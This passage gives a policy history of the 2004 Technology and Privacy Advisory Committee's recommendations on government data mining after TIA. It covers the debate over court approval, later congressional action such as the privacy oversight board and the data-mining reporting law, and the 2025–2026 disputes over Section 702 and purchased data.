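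The Inspector General had proposed an ombudsman to deal only with technology like TIA, but the committee's privacy officer would have had a broader job. The committee wanted the officer to report directly to Congress, as the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security already did. An official who depends entirely on the Secretary may find it hard to object to a programme the Secretary favours. The research was to cover more accurate data mining, better privacy protection and what Nextgov's *Group issues privacy tips* (2004) describes as the "legal, ethical, social and practical issues". Agencies would also need this research to meet the committee's rules, since an agency head could hardly certify that a system worked without good test evidence.

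Rumsfeld had no authority over the rest of the government, so the last five recommendations asked him to urge action by the President and, for three of them, by Congress as well:

- adopt one framework of law, technology, training and oversight to protect privacy in national security and law enforcement work;
- appoint a committee drawn from several agencies to keep their privacy protections consistent;
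- appoint outside advisers to the President;
- provide for oversight of data mining by the courts and by elected leaders;
- support research across the government similar to that proposed for the Defense Department.

Marsh told the House that the committee wanted a privacy officer in every federal agency. At least once a year, that officer and the agency head would together brief Congress on the agency's compliance with privacy law and its other efforts to protect privacy. They would report how many data mining systems the agency had, what the systems were for, and whether they were likely to hold identifiable information about U.S. persons. They would also give the number and general scope of the written findings and court orders, which would let Congress notice if an agency was relying on a few broad programme orders instead of applying for individual searches.

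The advisory committee asked each house of Congress to choose one committee to receive all these reports. Other committees could still oversee particular agencies, but the chosen committee would follow data mining across the government. Marsh, a former congressman, admitted that persuading Congress to rearrange its committees would be an "uphill battle". He preferred the Judiciary Committee for the lead role because he thought the basic questions were constitutional and legal.

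## The dispute over court approval and what became of the recommendations, 2004 to 2026

The Defense Department announced on 27 May 2004 that Donald Rumsfeld had received the committee's report. In the department's *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004), he called it "a useful contribution to the national dialogue" but did not promise to adopt any of its recommendations. The department said some of the issues lay outside its purview and expected the committee's members to brief other agencies. Rumsfeld also suggested that the September 11 Commission, then completing its inquiry, might benefit from hearing their findings. He could, however, have appointed a privacy officer and required written findings in his own department without action by Congress.

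### The case against court approval

Floyd Abrams's separate statement takes up about four pages of the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's report, and William Coleman's takes up more than twenty. Abrams (2004) says in *Fighting Terrorism While Guarding Privacy*, a letter to the Washington Post, that Coleman was the only member who "dissented on certain matters".

Abrams was answering Heather Mac Donald's *Common Sense and Computer Analysis*, which the newspaper had published on 31 May. Mac Donald called the requirement for court approval irrational. She wrote that an analyst could read millions of the Pentagon's own intelligence records to look for suspects who shared phone numbers, but would need a judge's permission to have a computer do the same. She thought this was backwards because a computer selects items by rule and understands nothing about them. She compared pattern-based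 searches to a police officer watching a street for someone casing a jewellery store. She complained that the committee would even make the defense secretary approve Google searches. The government received 126 million intercepts a day, and she argued that a court application for every computer search would halt intelligence work.

Abrams replied that the committee had recommended no change for searches based on suspicion of a specific person. He did not address Mac Donald's points about the Pentagon's own files or web searches. Peter Harsha (2004), writing for the Computing Research Association, was unsure whether Mac Donald had read the rule correctly.

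The committee's wording, which Cate quotes at length, settles much of the argument. These are the approvals that it would have added to existing law:

| Kind of search | Agency head's written authorisation | Court approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion of a particular person | No | No |
| Foreign intelligence involving no U.S. persons | No | No |
| Federal employees, in connection with their jobs | No | No |
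| Information free to the public, such as web pages | Yes | No |
| Anonymised records about U.S. persons | Yes | Only to identify someone |
| Identifiable records about U.S. persons | Yes | Yes, for one search or a whole programme |

Mac Donald was largely right about the Pentagon's own files. The foreign intelligence exemption applied only where the data did not involve U.S. persons, so it was narrower than press summaries suggested. An agency holding millions of intercepts can rarely be sure that none of them involve U.S. persons, so some of the work on TIA's test network would probably have needed approval.

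She also had a point about Google. An analyst browsing the web for extremist chat rooms would be doing what anyone can do, and it is hard to see what privacy a senior official's signature would protect. But the written finding was supposed to cover a system and its purposes, so one finding, made without a judge, could probably have authorised a whole office's web searches.

Her claim that agencies would have to go to court every time was wrong, because one order could cover an entire programme. In an emergency, the agency head or one designated official only had to certify that there was no time to get an order first. The department then had 48 hours to apply to the court, or longer after a catastrophic attack, and had to stop if the court refused.

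The legal test was also fairly easy to meet. The agency needed "specific and articulable facts" showing that the search followed the committee's other rules, was reasonably related to stopping terrorists, was likely to produce relevant information, and could not practicably use anonymised data. In the hypothetical search of 200 million people, a government lawyer could argue that the search was likely to produce relevant information because it would find some plotters, even though 99 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent.

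Programme-wide approval therefore answers most of Mac Donald's complaint about delay, but it weakens the protection because a judge who approves a programme in advance does not see the individual searches analysts later make. The committee relied on audits at least once a year to check those searches.

Mac Donald's comparison with a human reader is less convincing. Nobody could read 126 million intercepts a day, so the software allows searches that would otherwise never happen. Her point that a computer understands nothing is a good reason to let it search anonymised records, which the committee's rules already encouraged.

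### Replies from lawyers and from Marsh

Intelligence officials, civil libertarians and technologists argued over the same questions at a private conference in June 2004. The American Bar Association's *Counterterrorism Technology and Privacy* (2005) reports that some participants wanted the government to face no higher burden of proof for a computer search of personal data than for a search by a person. Participants also disagreed, as DARPA and the ACLU did, over whether merely looking at someone's record violates their privacy.

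Others worried about what officials might do with the results. As a counterterrorism measure, the Justice Department had asked people from some mostly Muslim countries to register, then arrested some of them for unrelated violations. One suggestion was a "hold harmless" rule to protect people who cooperated with a terrorism investigation from other consequences. The committee's written finding would have limited the purposes of a search in advance, but it would not have given this protection to the people the search identified.

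Two subcommittees of the House Judiciary Committee held a joint hearing on 20 August 2004, during the summer recess, on the recommendations of the advisory committee and the September 11 Commission. John Marsh cared more about having a judge involved than about which court it was. He suspected that the lack of outside accountability had contributed to public unrest about TIA and about CAPPS II, a planned system for screening airline passengers. The provision for court approval after an emergency search was meant to show that even the war on terrorism did not justify abandoning judicial review.

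Marsh's flexibility about which court would give approval helped the proposal withstand its most careful criticism. Lee and Schwartz (2005), in *Beyond the "War" on Terrorism*, saw considerable merit in having a judge approve pattern-based searches, but thought the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was usually the wrong court. It would not normally have authorised the original collection of the data, it had no particular expertise in data mining, and some searches would serve ordinary law enforcement. They preferred a regular federal court or a new specialised one. Ronald Lee had been general counsel of the National Security Agency, so his support for judicial approval counts against the idea that no intelligence agency could work under it.

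### What the Pentagon and Congress adopted

Newton Minow complained in May 2006 that the administration and Congress had largely ignored the report. He was speaking to Renee Montagne in a radio interview, *Safeguarding Privacy While Mining Data*, prompted by news of the National Security Agency's domestic eavesdropping and collection of phone records. Minow still thought a court warrant was essential when dealing with American citizens.

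Three months later the Deputy Secretary of Defense initialled as "approved" every recommendation that applied to the department, according to a letter cited by Cate. The department's general counsel sent that letter in September 2006 to the chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a new federal watchdog. The approval went much further than Rumsfeld's statement, but the department could not carry out the most important rule by itself, because the surveillance court hears only the kinds of case Congress assigns to it, and Congress had not given it authority over data mining.

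Cate concluded in 2008 that Congress had failed to respond to the problem. He called Congress's behaviour erratic because some of its laws required or encouraged data mining and others prohibited it. He also acknowledged how much the committee had left to the agencies. The only absolute, substantive requirement in its recommendations was that data mining should comply with the law.

Congress did act on internal oversight, mainly because of the September 11 Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2010) traces the board to a Commission recommendation. Congress created it in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President, where critics thought it could not judge independently. Roll Call's *White House Vets Privacy Report* (2007) reports that disputes over money and members delayed the board's start until March 2006. The board's first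 annual report found no major problems with most of the administration's surveillance programmes.

In August 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. The same law required the main security departments, including Defense, to designate senior privacy and civil liberties officers who would report to Congress. These officers closely resemble the official the advisory committee had proposed, and members of Congress had heard about both sets of recommendations at the same hearing in 2004. But the findings in the U.S. Code's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Protection and Oversight* refer to the Commission, so the advisory committee probably had at most a secondary influence.

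Even after the board became independent, it sometimes lacked the members it needed to function. By May 2010 President Obama had not nominated anyone to it. Once it had members, it could be an effective critic. In January 2014 a majority concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a viable legal basis, although judges of the surveillance court had been approving the programme since 2006. The board can examine agencies' records and give advice, but it cannot stop a programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum.

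The 2007 law also contained the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act, which requires each agency that uses or develops data mining to report to Congress every year on the technology, the sources of data, how well the method is likely to work and its effect on privacy. The committee had wanted similar yearly briefings. In July 2003, before the committee issued its report, Senator Russ Feingold had introduced a bill to require such reports. Senators returned to the subject in January 2007, at the hearing printed in the U.S. Senate's *Balancing Privacy and Security*.

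The Act's definition of data mining is much narrower than the committee's, which covered almost any government search of a database about U.S. persons. The Act covers only pattern-based searches for signs of terrorist or criminal activity. It excludes searches that start from a particular person or group, and searches meant solely to detect fraud in government programmes or protect government computers.

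The narrower definition spares agencies from reporting every routine query, but it also leaves out much intelligence work. In his first report under the Act, in 2008, the Director of National Intelligence explained that analysts often used link analysis, which falls outside the definition because it starts from a known or suspected terrorist. Cate preferred a broad definition because of such searches, which spread outward from the initial suspect. An agency can therefore comply fully with the Act and still tell Congress little about how it searches Americans' records.

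Congress did not adopt the advisory committee's proposal for a single oversight committee in each house. Lee and Schwartz note that the September 11 Commission had also asked for simpler oversight of intelligence and homeland security. In 2025 and 2026, the judiciary committees were still holding hearings on surveillance, while advocates also lobbied the separate intelligence committees.

### Doubts about whether the searches work

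In 2008, after a three-year study co-chaired by former Secretary of Defense William Perry, the National Research Council was more sceptical of data mining than the committee had been. Dark Reading's *Counterterrorist Data Mining Needs Privacy Protection* quotes the Council's conclusion that automated terrorist identification "is neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". But the Council accepted that various technologies could be useful for security if agencies used them lawfully, with oversight and an understanding of their limits.

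Cate explains why the problem is so difficult. Companies can study millions of past purchases to predict what customers will buy, yet their targeted catalogues drew an average response of only 2.24% in 2007. Intelligence agencies have very few past attacks to learn from, each attack differs from the last, and terrorists try to hide. The agencies' mistakes also do far more harm than an unwanted catalogue does.

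Experience in Germany was also discouraging. After the September 11 attacks, police in Hessen obtained a judge's approval to search university students' personal data for possible terrorists, but Lee and Schwartz report that the search appears to have produced no useful leads. They also doubted that the U.S. government could manage the data, because Senator Edward Kennedy had found himself on a no-fly list and the FBI had abandoned a $170 million computer system. They wanted more work on data quality than the committee had proposed.

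Software has improved greatly since 2008, but that does not make terrorist attacks more common or provide many more past cases to learn from. The Council's conclusion also concerned identifying terrorists automatically, which is harder than choosing records for an analyst to check. The committee's rules would have allowed for success or failure, because they required an agency head to be satisfied that a system worked before approving it. A programme that performed as badly as the German search should have failed that test.

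### Court approval and purchased data in 2025 and 2026

Congress never enacted the committee's rule on court approval, but it gave the surveillance court a programme-wide role in a related field. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. The court reviews the programme's procedures each year. The American Prospect (2026) reports that a judge renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, allowing it to run until March 2027 even if Congress does not extend the law. The judge also objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process the messages.

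That ruling gives some support to the committee's plan, because a judge reviewing a whole programme noticed a problem with the search tools. The public learned of the ruling only because the New York Times reported it three weeks later.

The current dispute is over whether the FBI should need a court order to search this data for information about Americans. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, testified to the Senate that a limited warrant rule had applied to some criminal investigations from 2018 to 2024 and that the FBI never complied with it. She also described baseless searches for the communications of protesters, journalists and members of Congress. Klein (2026), in testimony dated the same day, opposed requiring a court order. He cited findings by the Justice Department's inspector general that the FBI had carried out all the search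 reforms Congress enacted in 2024 and that improper searches had fallen substantially.

Goitein's evidence also points to a risk in the committee's proposal, because a rule requiring court approval achieves little if nobody enforces it. Klein's evidence suggests that tighter internal rules can help, though it does not show that they are enough. The committee would have required both court approval and regular audits. But many of the searches now in dispute would not have needed a judge's approval, because the committee's rules exempted FBI agents who had a specific reason to suspect an American. The searches for protesters would not have qualified for that exemption if they were as baseless as Goitein says.

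Purchased data is closer to what people originally feared about TIA. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine by requiring a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been. But Laperruque (2025), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the House Judiciary Committee that agencies could buy sensitive data they would need a court order to demand. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains that a company barred from selling data to the government can sell it to a data broker, which can then resell it to the government. Participants at the 2004 conference had predicted that if agencies could not use the new tools, they would end up buying information they were not allowed to collect.

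The committee's rules would have covered pattern-based searches of such purchased data. Bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 would have limited these purchases and required warrants to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. Congress included neither measure when it renewed Section 702 in April 2024. A coalition of advocacy groups was still asking for both in Demand Progress's *Congress Must Enact Meaningful Section 702 Safeguards*.

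The issue also came up in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator quoted the chief executive's warning that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life.
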